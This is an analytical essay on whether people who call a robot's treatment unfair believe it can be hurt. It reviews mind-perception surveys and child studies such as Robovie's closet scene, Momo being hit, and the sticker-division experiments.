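# Do people who call a robot's treatment unfair believe it can be hurt?

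## What "unfair to a robot" can mean

When players leave a robot out of a game, or a robot gets less than a person for the same work, many people call it unfair. Psychologists and researchers in human-robot interaction study such judgments in adults and children, using physical robots, on-screen characters and chatbots. These judgments are hard to interpret because people call loaded dice unfair as well as the neglect of a child. Someone who calls a robot's treatment unfair may or may not believe that the robot has feelings and that the treatment hurt them. Whether any machine feels is a separate question, and answering it would not tell us what a spectator meant.

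Suppose two people and a robot play catch for 30 throws. With equal turns, each player would receive about 10. The robot receives 2, and the people receive the other 28. A spectator says, "That was unfair to the robot."

The score is made up, but psychologists run similar games. To study ostracism (ignoring and excluding someone), they use Cyberball, an on-screen ball-tossing game in which the experimenter controls how often each player gets the ball. *Vicarious ostracism*, a review of experiments on people who watch an exclusion, reports that the excluded player usually gets two tosses at the start and then no more. *Inducing and blocking the goal to belong in an experimental setting* describes a fair game of 30 throws, in which each player passes the ball nine or ten times. In *How low can you still go?*, Marinucci, Pagliaro and colleagues (2025) put a robot in the excluded player's place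 and asked onlookers what they thought of it.

### Four readings and what follows from each

The spectator could mean only that two is much less than ten, which is the imbalance reading. On the norm reading, the spectator means that the two people broke a rule of good conduct, such as the rule that everyone who joins a game gets a turn. On the standing reading, the spectator means that the players owed the robot better treatment, whether or not it feels anything. On the suffering reading, the spectator means that the players wronged the robot and it felt hurt.

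Asking the spectator what else they believe is more informative than asking them to pick one of these readings, which is unlikely to help much because few people have worked out which one they mean. Each reading commits its holder to some further beliefs and leaves others open.

| Reading | Is the robot upset? | Did the players behave badly? | Is sparing the robot worth a cost? | Would the verdict survive learning that the robot feels nothing? |
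|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imbalance | Need not be | Need not have | No reason to think so | Yes |
| Norm | Need not be | Yes | Perhaps, to uphold the rule | Yes, unless the rule is about causing distress |
| Standing | Need not be | Yes, unless they have an excuse | Yes, for the robot's sake | Yes |
| Suffering | Yes | Yes, unless they have an excuse | Yes, for the robot's sake | No |

Unlike the other readings, the imbalance reading doesn't require anyone to be at fault. A die that lands on six too often is unfair even if nobody did anything wrong. Someone who means "unfair" in this sense should still call the ball game unfair if a random number generator had picked the receiver of every throw.

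The norm and standing readings are harder to tell apart, because both imply that the players did something wrong and neither requires the robot to have feelings. The main way to separate them is to ask what a person would give up to correct the treatment, provided it is clear who would benefit. A parent who interrupts the game to make a child throw to the robot may be thinking only of the child's manners. Suppose the game is over, the two players have gone home, and a spectator could spend ten minutes giving the robot the throws it missed. On the norm reading, the spectator has little reason to bother, since no one's conduct would improve. On the standing reading, there is some reason to do it, because the robot still hasn't had the throws the players owed it. The sacrifice has to be small for this to be a fair test, because a person can sincerely think that a robot has a claim and still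 refuse to give up a day's pay for it.

The last column separates the suffering reading from the other three. If the spectator learns from a source she trusts that the robot feels nothing, the suffering reading no longer applies. She may still say "unfair", but she now means it in one of the other three senses. A researcher who records only whether she still uses the word will miss this change, so it is worth also recording how strongly she holds the verdict and what reason she gives.

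These commitments are more useful for ruling out a reading than for confirming one. A spectator who denies that the robot is upset cannot hold the suffering reading. One who thinks it is upset might hold that reading, but she might also call only the count unfair and regard the robot's distress as a separate matter. People's answers also don't always match a single row of the table. The onlookers in Marinucci and colleagues' experiments credited an excluded robot with more negative emotion and also thought worse of the humans, as one would expect under the suffering reading. Zhou, Porat and Van Zalk (2024), in *Humans mindlessly treat AI virtual agents as social beings*, found that participants in a similar game felt more sympathy for an excluded AI agent but did not think worse of the person who excluded it. That combination doesn't fit any row well, unless the participants thought the person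 had an excuse.

### Patients, agents and robots that pursue goals

Two terms from moral philosophy distinguish the readings more exactly. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, so its treatment matters for its own sake. A moral agent is a being that can do right or wrong and be held responsible for it. An infant is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent, while a healthy adult is both. On the standing and suffering readings, the robot is a moral patient. The norm reading requires only that the two people with the ball be moral agents, and the imbalance reading requires neither moral patients nor moral agents.

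Banks (2021), in *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, separates three questions about robots as moral patients: whether a robot has the properties that would make it one, whether people ought to treat it as one, and whether people perceive it as one. Only the third is about what spectators believe. Banks also distinguishes direct moral consideration, which rests on a thing's inherent value, from indirect consideration, which rests on some value outside it. A teacher who tells pupils not to kick the robot because it belongs to the school gives it indirect consideration. In the ball game, someone who objects only because the exclusion sets a bad example does the same.

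A robot can also have functional agency without being a moral agent or a moral patient. Functional agency is the capacity to pursue goals, plan and respond, whether or not the thing feels anything. The ball-playing robot has a modest amount of it because it tracks the ball, positions its arm for the catch and selects a player to throw to. These abilities don't make it blameworthy for a bad throw, but they matter to the standing reading, which must base the robot's claim on something other than feeling. The obvious basis is that the robot was trying to play and the others stopped it.

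### The two dimensions of mind perception

Much of the research on these beliefs starts from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), a survey that examined whether people place minds on a single scale, from less mind to more, or on several. Mind perception means judging which mental capacities another being has.

For *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys about 13 characters through a website. Seven of the characters were living humans: a seven-week-old fetus, a five-month-old baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The other six were a frog, a pet dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet. The paper's *Supporting Online Material* includes the introduction to Kismet given to respondents, which describes it as one of a new class of "sociable"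 robots and says it picks up social signals from people and replies through gaze, facial expression, posture and vocal babbles.

Each survey covered a single mental capacity or personal judgment. Eighteen were about capacities, such as feeling pain, and six were about judgments, such as which character the respondent liked more. In the pain survey, for example, respondents saw all 78 possible pairs of the 13 characters and marked on a five-point scale which of the two was more capable of feeling pain. Gray and colleagues averaged the ratings for each character and looked for capacities that rose and fell together across characters. They found two groups, which together explained 97% of the variation in the ratings. Experience, the capacity to feel, included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage and joy, among others. Agency included self-control, morality, memory, recognizing emotions, planning,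 communication and thought. Other psychologists have since proposed models with one, three or five dimensions, but work on robots still commonly starts from these two.

As Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) summarize the result in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Kismet's Agency was between that of the chimpanzee and that of the five-year-old girl, but its Experience was about that of the dead woman. God also had a great deal of Agency and little Experience.

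The two dimensions also went with different moral judgments. One survey told respondents to suppose that both characters had caused a person's death and asked which deserved punishment more. The answers correlated strongly with Agency (0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match) and only weakly with Experience (0.22). Another survey asked which character respondents would find it more painful to harm, and those answers correlated strongly with Experience (0.85) and weakly with Agency (0.26). Gray and colleagues concluded that people link Agency to moral agency and so to responsibility, and Experience to moral patiency and so to rights. If that is right, we would expect people to give a robot like Kismet a fair amount of blame but very little protection.

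If the rule held without exception, it would be puzzling that the spectator objects on behalf of something with no more inner life than a corpse. But there are reasons to apply the rule loosely. Each correlation rests on only 13 characters. Respondents compared the characters with one another, so Kismet's low position means they thought it felt less than a dog or a baby, but doesn't show whether they thought it felt a little or nothing. The question about harm measured the respondents' own reluctance to harm a character, which can have many sources, rather than whether the character had a claim to be spared.

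More recent ratings leave more room for the possibility that people care how a robot is treated without believing it can feel. Ladak and colleagues had 975 US adults rate 14 AI systems and 12 other things on scales from 0 to 100, with each participant seeing about half of them. They measured moral patiency by asking how wrong it would be to harm the thing and how much moral concern it deserved. The AI systems all scored low, below an ant, but they scored higher on moral patiency than on experience. Jennie, a robot puppy built to comfort people, averaged 17 for experience and 36 for moral patiency. Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, averaged 5 and 18. Among the AI systems, perceived experience had about twice the weight of perceived agency in predicting moral patiency, but agency counted for more than it did among the animals, people and objects in the study. This gives some support to the idea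 that people can base a robot's moral standing partly on what it does.

The most striking case in those ratings was a river, which participants rated as having almost no experience but high moral patiency. So it is ordinary for people to think it wrong to harm something they believe feels nothing. But a river supplies drinking water and supports ecosystems, so concern for it may be indirect in Banks's sense. The same doubt applies to robots, which are usually someone's expensive property. Ladak and colleagues checked whether concern for owners could explain their results and thought it unlikely, though they acknowledged that two questions could not fully separate a wrong to the machine from a wrong to people connected with it.

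### What hurt feelings require

A spectator who says the excluded robot's feelings were hurt is making one of the strongest claims they could make about it. Hurt feelings are the distress felt at being rejected, slighted or left out. In *Emotional responses to interpersonal rejection* (2015), Leary lists them among the emotions that arise when people perceive that their relational value (roughly, how much others value their relationship with them) is low or in danger. To have hurt feelings, the robot would have to register the exclusion, care about it and feel bad.

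To register that it is being left out, a robot needs more than a count of the throws it receives. A count of 2 after 30 throws shows that the ball mostly went elsewhere, but a faulty ball launcher could have produced the same count. The count doesn't show that two people chose to send the ball elsewhere, and only that choice bears on how much they want the robot in the game.

Caring about being left out takes more than noticing it. A child who wants to go home may notice that nobody is throwing to her and be glad. The nearest thing to caring that an engineer could point to in a robot is a goal. If the robot's program favours actions that lead to more catches, being left out frustrates that goal. But a snub hurts the wish that these two people should want to play with you, and a robot can have the goal of catching balls without having that wish.

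Something can register a slight and have a stake in the outcome without feeling anything. If a city leaves a company off its list of bidders, the company can notice, object and sue. But participants in the study by Ladak and colleagues rated a corporation high in agency and low in experience. People can evidently think of something as having interests to defend but little or no capacity for distress, and they could think of a robot in the same way.

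The 2007 survey did not ask about hurt feelings as such, although its question about pain covered "physical or emotional pain". Gray and colleagues found that pain belonged mainly to Experience, while embarrassment and pride, which like hurt feelings depend on how one stands with other people, were split almost evenly between Experience and Agency. If hurt feelings are like embarrassment in this respect, a person who sincerely ascribes them to a robot is granting it a good deal of both kinds of mind. But a yes to "Was the robot hurt?" may be a figure of speech, like those people use about a car that won't start, so the questions about cost, and about learning that the robot feels nothing, are useful even when the spectator has already said that it was upset.

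A spectator can call the treatment unfair without assuming that the robot has an inner life, just by comparing its 2 throws with the 14 or so that each of the others received. Moral foundations theory, which Banks uses to sort moral judgments about robots, likewise separates fairness, which is violated by inequity and cheating, from care, which is violated by harm. The theory of dyadic morality, which Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, links the two more closely. It holds that people who see an intentional wrong tend to perceive a victim who can feel it. If that is right, people will tend to move from the norm reading to the suffering reading once the exclusion looks deliberate.

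Anyone who compares shares must already have a view about who is entitled to one. No spectator calls it unfair that the bench beside the court received no throws. Someone who objects that the robot received just 2 throws has already counted it as a player, perhaps only because it was standing in the circle with its arms out.

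## Robovie and the closet: children hear a robot say it is hurt

The ball-playing robot is silent when the others leave it out, so a spectator has to guess whether it minds. In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), the robot complained out loud, first that its treatment was unfair and then that its feelings were hurt. The researchers questioned 90 children who had watched this, and more of them agreed that the treatment was unfair than said that the robot has feelings.

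### The interrupted game

The children were 9, 12 or 15 years old, with 15 boys and 15 girls at each age. Each came alone to a laboratory at the University of Washington to meet Robovie, a wheeled humanoid robot with two arms and large camera eyes, built by a Japanese research institute. Robovie shook the child's hand, explained the corals in an aquarium, won a disagreement with the experimenter about where the corals came from, and asked for a hug. Hidden operators controlled everything it said and did, because no robot of the time could have kept up such a conversation and the researchers wanted every child to have nearly the same 15 minutes. According to *I, Robovie*, an episode of the podcast Undiscovered in which three of the researchers discuss the work, the idea came from a scene in Steven Spielberg's film *A.I.* where a mother shuts a robot boy in a closet.

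The session ended with a game of I Spy. While Robovie was guessing the child's object, a second experimenter came in, said it was time for the interview and told Robovie to go into the closet. The operators had the robot answer that this was not fair, that it had not had enough chances to guess, and that it should be able to finish the round. The experimenter replied that Robovie was just a robot and that this didn't matter to it. Robovie said that it did matter and that the remark hurt its feelings. At the closet door, it said it was scared of being alone in the dark, but the experimenter put it in anyway.

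The first experimenter, who had been sitting with the child, then conducted a 50-minute interview. These are the percentages of children who gave each answer:

| Answer | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with Robovie's complaint that the interruption was unfair | 90 | 100 | 73 | 88 |
| It was not all right to stop Robovie's turn | 70 | 93 | 57 | 73 |
| It was not all right to put Robovie in the closet | 57 | 70 | 37 | 54 |
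| Robovie has feelings | 67 | 70 | 43 | 60 |
| Robovie can be sad | 70 | 73 | 46 | 64 |
| Robovie is intelligent | 93 | 73 | 70 | 79 |

The interviewers also asked about putting a person or a broom in the closet in a similar situation. Almost all the children (98%) objected for the person, compared with 54% for Robovie and none for the broom.

### How many called it unfair without affirming feelings

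On the suffering reading, a child who calls the interruption unfair must think that Robovie felt it. The table shows that this cannot be true of every child who agreed with the complaint, because 88% agreed that the interruption was unfair and only 60% said Robovie has feelings. So at least 28% of the children, about 25 of the 90, agreed about the unfairness without clearly affirming that Robovie has feelings. The share would be larger if some of the children who affirmed feelings rejected the complaint. The same subtraction gives at least 23% of the 9-year-olds, 30% of the 12-year-olds and 30% of the 15-year-olds.

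At most 40% of the children could have called the interruption unfair without affirming that Robovie had feelings, because only 40% did not affirm feelings. Every 12-year-old agreed with the complaint, so the 30% of them who did not affirm feelings must all have called the interruption unfair.

"Did not clearly affirm" covers undecided, in-between and missing answers as well as denials, because Kahn and colleagues gave a point only for a clear yes when they built their scales from these answers. *Coding Manual for the "Robovie, You Need to Go into the Closet Now!" Study* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2010) describes one kind of in-between answer: Robovie acts as if it has feelings, but the child doesn't know whether it really does. Some of the 28% may therefore have been unsure. On a cautious version of the suffering reading, an unsure child could call the interruption unfair because it might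 have hurt the robot.

Other children may have believed Robovie had feelings without basing their verdict on that belief, so the share of verdicts that did not depend on feelings could be well above 28%. The coding manual includes the interviewers' question about whether Robovie really felt hurt and scared, as it had said. The answers would help here, but the 2012 article does not give them.

For the closet, the subtraction yields nothing, because fewer children objected to it than said Robovie had feelings. Across the ages, the share who objected to the closet (57%, 70% and 37%) also followed the share who believed in feelings (67%, 70% and 43%) quite closely, while far more children at every age called the lost turn unfair. These are group figures, so they don't prove that the same children gave both answers. But the pattern makes sense, because a player can lose a turn without feeling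 anything, whereas the obvious objection to a dark closet is that it is unpleasant to be in one.

The table also shows a smaller gap, between unfairness and blame. At least 15% of the children agreed that the interruption was unfair but did not clearly say that it was wrong to stop Robovie's turn. One child quoted in the manual said it was "all right to interrupt but it still wasn't fair", because the interview had to start and it was bad luck that this fell on the robot's turn. That explanation is close to the imbalance reading.

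### The reasons children gave

Children who said it was "not all right" to put Robovie in the closet could have meant that closets are bad for expensive equipment. Kahn and colleagues therefore used a stricter test of moral concern, taken from research on moral development. To count as reasoning morally, a child had to say that putting Robovie in the closet was wrong, say that it would still be wrong in a country where people put robots in closets all the time, and give a moral reason such as fairness to Robovie or its welfare. Only 31% of the children met all three conditions.

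That figure probably understates the share of children who cared. When the researchers applied the same test to a person in the closet, 74% passed, although 98% had objected. The other 24% presumably cared about the person too, but they either let another country's customs settle the matter or gave a reason that the coders did not count as moral. Still, the test cut the figure for Robovie by more than two fifths and the figure for a person by only a quarter, so objections on the robot's behalf were less firm.

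Among the reasons against the closet, welfare was about equally common for Robovie (50%) and for a person (55%), but fairness was much more common for Robovie (35% against 10%). It is unclear what these are percentages of, and neither the article nor the manual gives the counts. The base cannot be all 90 children, because only 44% of them gave any moral reason on Robovie's behalf, which is less than the 50% reported for welfare alone. If the base is the children who objected, about 17 cited fairness for Robovie and about 9 for a person. The manual also allowed coders to record several reasons for one child, so a child who appealed to fairness may also have mentioned hurt feelings.

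The welfare figures for Robovie and the person were similar, which counts against the idea that children think of a robot's claims in terms of fairness and a person's in terms of suffering. The two cases also differed in ways that have little to do with robots. The children had just watched Robovie lose its turn and complain about it, while the person was imaginary. A person in a closet also faces dangers that can keep children from thinking about turns. One child worried that the air would run out.

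The children's explanations are more helpful than the percentages because some show how a child could object without being convinced that the robot feels. One reasoned that people should get a fair chance, "so robots too". Another granted that Robovie "doesn't really have feelings" but said that it seems to have them and seems like a person, and that we shouldn't force a robot into a closet because we wouldn't force a person into one. A third thought that anything that appears to think for itself and have feelings should get equal treatment. All three fit the standing reading, and for the last two it was enough that the robot seemed to have feelings. Other children plainly held the suffering reading, like the one who said it was wrong because Robovie "felt really sad about it and scared".

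### Children who granted standing but little mind

The children's answers across the whole interview show how common such views were. Kahn and colleagues scored each child on three scales: four questions about Robovie's mind, six about it as a companion and 14 about its moral standing. They then used a computer to group children with similar answers. The largest group (32%) scored high on all three scales. A second (31%) scored high on mind and companionship but only moderately on moral standing, and a third (28%) scored moderate to low throughout. The fourth group, eight children (9%), averaged 10.3 out of 14 for moral standing, nearly as much as the first group, but only 1.6 out of 4 for mind.

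These eight come closest to holding the standing reading as a general view of robots. Four of them were 15, which is too few to draw conclusions about age. Their low scores for mind also don't show that they denied feelings. The scale included intelligence and interest in the aquarium, so a child could score 1 or 2 by affirming only sadness and feelings.

The group is also much smaller than the 25 or more children who agreed that cutting Robovie's turn short was unfair but didn't clearly affirm that it had feelings. At least 17 of those children must have been in the other groups, and many were probably in the third, whose members averaged just 2.3 out of 14 for moral standing. These children apparently thought Robovie should have had its full turn but granted it little other moral standing, as we would expect if they were applying the rules of I Spy to whoever was playing.

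Even among the children who objected to the closet, most did not treat Robovie as free. Only 14% said that a person cannot own it, and 11% that a person cannot sell it. A third thought it should be allowed to vote in a presidential election, including 53% of the 9-year-olds but 20% of the 15-year-olds. 42% said Robovie should be paid if it taught people about coral all day. One child argued that a human would get paid for doing the same thing. Others replied that Robovie has no family to support and already has everything it needs. So a child can consistently think that a robot is owed its turn in a game but not wages, on the grounds that it can use the turn but doesn't need money.

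The answers changed when the researchers asked the children to imagine that aliens land on an Earth where no humans are left and find Robovie. Most children said it would be wrong for the aliens to store it in a warehouse for a few years (72%), make it their servant (72%), sell it (63%) or crush it for recycling (79%). With no human owner to offend, these objections look more like concern for the robot itself than like the indirect concern that Banks describes, though one child wanted to save Robovie from the crusher because it would be too valuable as the last relic of our civilization. The wording of the questions partly explains why objections to selling rose from 11% to 63%. The interviewers had asked whether a person *can* sell Robovie, which a child might take as a question about what shops do, but they asked whether it would be *all right* for the aliens to sell it.

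### A complaint in the robot's own words

The most serious problem with the 88% is that the children did not choose the word "unfair". The interviewer reminded them of the robot's whole complaint and asked whether they agreed or disagreed. The complaint contained three claims (that the interruption was not fair, that Robovie had had too few chances, and that it should be able to finish), and a child who accepted only one of them might well have said "agree". The researchers did not test a version in which Robovie went into the closet without complaining, so we can't tell how many children would have objected unprompted. Some did speak up during the scene. In a recording that Undiscovered broadcast, a 15-year-old tells the experimenter to let Robovie finish and then apologizes to the robot.

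Robovie also said that its feelings were hurt, so a child who agreed with everything it said should have accepted both complaints. The gap between 88% and 60% suggests that the children were more discerning, but part of it may come from how the questions were worded. The interviewers quoted the robot when they asked about unfairness, whereas "Does Robovie have feelings?" was a plain question. They also asked a plain question about the turn, and 73% of the children said that stopping it was not all right. Using that figure, the minimum share who objected without clearly affirming feelings falls from 28% to 13%, or about 12 children. The 13% figure is safer, though it is based on disapproval rather than a judgment of unfairness.

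Few of the children seem to have realized that hidden operators were controlling Robovie, so most were probably not judging how one adult had treated another adult's puppet. Near the end of the interview, the experimenter mentioned another child who thought that a person at a computer was controlling Robovie, and asked whether that child was right. Although the question invited agreement, 81% rejected the idea. Only 60% affirmed that Robovie has feelings, so at least 21% thought that nobody was controlling it but did not clearly affirm that it feels. These children seem to have credited Robovie with functional agency without clearly crediting it with experience. They could therefore have thought it wrong to stop a player who was trying to guess, without believing that the player could be hurt.

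The children may only have been playing along, as an audience does with a character in a play. Kahn and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because the children kept to their answers through a long interview in which they sometimes had to defend them. They also cited a robot dinosaur study in which Rachel Severson, a member of their team, asked children directly whether they were pretending. By their account, this revealed pretence about a stuffed animal but not about the robot. Shen (2015), in *Children's Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot*, reports instead that the amount of pretence did not differ between the two, and that Severson concluded her method had probably failed to detect pretence about either. If Shen is right, the dinosaur study gives little reason to rule out that the children interviewed about Robovie were pretending.

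A child who says "yes, he has feelings" could be reporting an emotional reaction to Robovie rather than pretending or stating a considered belief. Adults reacted to the robot too. Nathan Freier, who often played the experimenter who sent Robovie away, told Undiscovered that doing it again and again "played with my mind a little bit", although he knew how the robot worked and had operated it himself. Severson remembered apologizing to Robovie for turning back to her work. Neither thought that it had feelings.

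### A robot with its real abilities

Shen, who had worked on the Robovie study as a student, designed an experiment that avoids several of these problems. She tested 120 children, half of them aged 8 or 9 and half 14 or 15. Half of each age group met a commercially available robot she called Momo, which was about a foot tall and had a smartphone for a face. The other half met the same software on the phone alone. No hidden operator helped Momo, and Shen made sure every child saw it fail to understand at least two questions. Then a member of her team came in, asked it something it could not answer, tried four more times with growing irritation, and hit it on the head with a book. Momo looked dazed and reported memory corruption and lost data, but did not complain about unfairness or hurt feelings.

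Among the children who met the robot, all the younger ones and 90% of the older ones said that hitting it was not all right. As in the Robovie study, Shen then counted only those who said the same about hitting it in another country and gave a moral reason on the robot's own behalf. That left 93% of the younger children and 43% of the older ones. Under the traditional list of moral reasons, which excludes reasons that appeal only to the robot's emotions, the figures were 77% and 30%. For the software on the phone, they were 47% and 13%.

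In the same group, 70% of the younger children and 47% of the older ones said that hitting a basic mobile phone was not all right either, but only one child gave a moral reason on the phone's behalf. Much of what sounds like concern for a machine may be concern for its owner. The children gave different reasons for Momo, so their concern for the robot doesn't seem to depend on hidden operators or on a robot that objects to how it is treated.

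The reasons also changed with age. Of the 28 younger children who met Shen's conditions for the robot, 79% said that it has emotions and 7% appealed to fairness. Of the 13 older children who met them, 8% said that it has emotions and 38% appealed to fairness. One participant called the blow unfair because Momo had trouble hearing, which makes it a punishment for something the robot couldn't help. So some teenagers appealed to fairness without the robot suggesting it, and mostly without attributing ordinary feelings to it. But they were only five children, one in six of the older children who met the robot. Age may also matter for reasons unrelated to robots, since children's views on unequal shares change as they grow up.

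Shen's study is a better test of whether children care about robots than of what they mean by "unfair". The robot is hit with a book rather than left out, and children generally take physical harm more seriously than unfair treatment. Shen thought the closet scene might have understated their concern for this reason, and noted that a quarter of the children had failed the strict test even for a person. Neither study included adults. In Severson's dinosaur study, as Shen reports it, 52% of 10-year-olds but only 12% of adults met the conditions for a moral objection to hitting the robot, so the Robovie figures may be a poor guide to what adult spectators think.

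Among the children who met Shen's conditions for the robot, 54% of the older ones and 36% of the younger ones said that Momo's emotions were artificial but that it was still wrong to hit it. A yes-or-no question about feelings cannot capture that reason. A 14-year-old thought the robot had looked as if it cared a little, "like it's programmed to", but didn't know whether it had real feelings. A 15-year-old who had met Momo only on the phone went further, saying that its feelings were programmed and not necessarily the same as ours, but that it would still be sad if someone was mean to it. There were signs of a similar attitude in the Robovie study, where 38% of the children would not say whether the robot was living, and one called it "half living, half not". If the 14-year-old had given her answer about Robovie, Kahn and colleagues would have scored it the same way as a flat denial that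 the robot has feelings.

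## The sticker experiments: judging the split and judging the robot's anger

Robovie complained of unfair treatment and hurt feelings in the same scene, so the children who agreed may partly have been siding with a robot they liked. In *When it is ok to give the Robot Less*, Ayalon, Hok and colleagues (2023) used a robot that says nothing. In two experiments with 273 children aged 4 to 9, they described a robot or a child who went without a sticker while another child got one. They then asked separately how fair the split was, how mad the one without a sticker would be, and whether to undo the split.

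### A sticker that nobody else could have

The task adapts one that Alex Shaw, a member of the team, had devised with Kristina Olson. In *Children Discard a Resource to Avoid Inequity*, Shaw and Olson (2012) asked children aged 3 to 8 to divide items between two other children. Both recipients got the same number, with one item left over. The participants could either give the spare item to one particular recipient or throw it in the trash. The 6- to 8-year-olds preferred to waste the item to keep the shares equal, even though giving it away would have taken nothing from the other child.

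This preference can be very strong. *The Dilemma of Dividing Five Candies Between Two Children* (2024), an article for young readers, describes a version in which two children have two erasers each and a fifth is left over. More than 90% of 6- to 8-year-olds in the United States and Israel threw the fifth eraser away, as did about 70% in China. When the spare item was a smartphone or money, about half still threw it away.

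Shaw and Olson also examined whether children throw the item away to avoid upsetting the recipient who would get less, and concluded that this wasn't the reason. The recipients were human children, who can get upset. If children's objections to unequal shares don't depend on expecting distress even when the recipient can feel it, a child who objects on a robot's behalf needn't be thinking about distress either.

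The objection seems to require a second recipient of the right kind. Ayalon and colleagues report that when Shaw and Olson told children the other "recipient" was just a box where the experimenter would put things, the children gave the spare item to the child recipient. So it is an open question whether children treat a robot more like the second child or the box.

In the new experiments, the experimenter made the decision and the children judged it. Over a video call, the experimenter showed them pictures of a child and a robot and said that both had done a really good job of clearing up around the house. The robot was Patricc, a bare mechanical skeleton of an upper body. The experimenter had only one sticker as a prize and chose to give it to the pictured child rather than throw it away. In the comparison version, a second child took the robot's place.

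The robot would have ended up with nothing whichever option the experimenter chose, so a child who calls the decision unfair can't mean that it deprived the robot of a sticker. The child might object simply because one helper has a prize and the other doesn't, which is the imbalance reading. A child who noticed that the experimenter never considered giving the sticker to the robot might be objecting to favouritism, which is the norm reading. Or the child might think the robot had earned a prize by doing its share of the tidying, which is the standing reading. The task does little to separate these three readings, but the question about anger helps to separate them from the suffering reading.

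Children rated fairness by first choosing "fair" or "unfair" and then "very" or "a little", which gave a score from 1 (very unfair) to 4 (very fair). They rated anger by picking one of four circles of different sizes, also scored from 1 to 4.

### Two experiments, two patterns

| Children | Fairness, robot lost | Fairness, child lost | Anger, robot lost | Anger, child lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
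| Experiment 1, all ages | 2.05 | 1.53 | 3.17 | 3.28 |
| Experiment 1, ages 4–5 | not reported | not reported | 3.65 | 3.32 |
| Experiment 1, ages 8–9 | not reported | not reported | 2.67 | 3.25 |
| Experiment 2, all ages | 2.37 | 1.84 | 2.59 | 3.31 |
| Experiment 2, ages 4–5 | 2.17 | 1.98 | 3.15 | 3.20 |
| Experiment 2, ages 8–9 | 2.78 | 1.49 | 1.78 | 3.59 |

In Experiment 1, 139 children in the United States each saw and judged a still picture of either the robot or a second child. They thought the split was less unfair to the robot than to the child, but their average rating for the robot, 2.05, still amounts to "a little unfair". They expected the robot to be almost as mad as a child would be.

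Older children expected much less anger from the robot than younger children did (the correlation with age was −0.467), but fairness ratings for the robot barely changed with age (−0.03). If children had judged the split's unfairness by how angry they thought it made the robot, the older ones should have rated it as less unfair.

When the loser was human, older children called the split more unfair than younger children did (a correlation of −0.333 between age and the fairness score), but they expected about the same amount of anger. This was the reverse of the pattern for the robot, where expected anger changed with age but the fairness verdict did not. Both results suggest that children don't simply base one answer on the other.

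But the flat line for the robot could also result from two opposite changes. Children seem to get stricter about unequal shares as they grow up, judging by the ratings for the human loser. They might also get more lenient about this case, because the robot doesn't mind, and the two changes could cancel out. Experiment 1 can't rule this out. The age trends in fairness ratings for the robot and the child did not differ reliably (p = 0.12, where researchers usually require less than 0.05).

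Ayalon and colleagues suspected that a still picture had let children imagine the kind of robot they know from films. So in Experiment 2, they showed 134 children in Israel an 11-second video of Patricc moving stiffly and mechanically before the story. This time every child judged both the robot loser and the human loser.

The youngest children still barely distinguished between a child and the robot. The oldest now thought that a child would be very mad and the robot hardly at all (3.59 against 1.78), and that the split was much less unfair to the robot (2.78 against 1.49). With age, children rated the split as fairer to the robot (0.193) and expected the robot to be less mad (−0.462), so here the two judgments changed together.

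Someone who favours the suffering reading can point out that once children clearly see a machine, they stop expecting anger and also judge the split less unfair. But the fairness judgments changed much less. Between the youngest and oldest groups, expected anger fell by 1.37 points, while the fairness rating rose by only 0.61 on a scale of the same length. The oldest children's average fairness rating was 2.78, which is below "a little fair", so at least four of the 37 must have said that the split was unfair. It is also possible that neither judgment caused the other. Older children may have concluded from the jerky movements that Patricc was more like the box than like a second child, and so thought it a poor candidate for a prize and unlikely to complain.

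The video may not fully explain the difference between the experiments, which also took place in different countries. Judging two recipients in a row invites comparison, and there are signs that this exaggerated the contrast between the robot and the human child. The oldest children gave the robot an average anger rating of 2.13 when they heard about it first, but 1.55 when they had already judged the human child. Those who judged the robot first all gave the human child the highest anger rating. The 2.13 average is fairer to compare with the 2.67 from Experiment 1, and using it makes the difference between the experiments about 40% smaller.

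### Taking the sticker back

The last question was whether the experimenter should take the sticker away from the winner and throw it in the trash. In Experiment 1, 58% of the children said yes when the loser was a child and 41% when it was the robot. Both figures are well below the 90% who threw away the spare eraser. This may be partly because taking a prize from a child who already has it is harsher than never awarding it, and because this sample also included 4- and 5-year-olds.

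Ayalon and colleagues treated the gap between 58% and 41% as no support for their prediction because their statistical model predicted individual children's choices poorly. That justifies caution, but it doesn't show that the loser's identity made no difference. The gap narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053), and its growth with age met it (p = 0.019). The article's coefficients imply that about half of 5-year-olds would undo the split for either loser. At age 9, about 70% would undo it for a child, but only about a quarter for the robot.

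If those estimates are roughly right, older American children still called the split unfair to the robot but were less willing than younger ones to do anything about it. That would mean their willingness to act depended more on how angry they expected the robot to be than on whether they thought the split was fair. In Experiment 2, children were again more willing to let the winner keep the sticker when the loser was the robot (p = 0.024). The article gives no percentages for that experiment, and the growth of the gap with age was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

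This question doesn't test what children think the robot is owed. In the ball game, a spectator could give up ten minutes to let the robot have its missing throws. Here the participant gives up nothing, the robot gets nothing, and another child loses a prize. Someone could believe that the robot deserved a sticker as much as the child did and still think it mean to take one back when the robot gains nothing by it.

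### What a low anger rating leaves open

The group averages support only the conclusion that judgments of fairness and expectations of anger can change differently with age. They don't show how the two are related in individual children, because Ayalon and colleagues did not report a correlation between each child's two ratings. Suppose half of the 8-year-olds called the split very unfair and expected the robot to be furious, while the other half called it fair and expected the robot to be calm. Every child's answers would fit the suffering reading, but the averages would show only moderate unfairness and moderate anger. The team has made the data public, so anyone could check how the ratings are related.

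A child could also give a low anger rating while believing that the robot can feel. The question was "How mad do you think the robot will be?", which presupposes some anger. A child who thought robots cannot be angry had to pick the smallest circle, as did a child who thought this robot would be slightly annoyed. No one asked whether the robot would be sad or hurt, and a child could expect it to feel left out but not mad.

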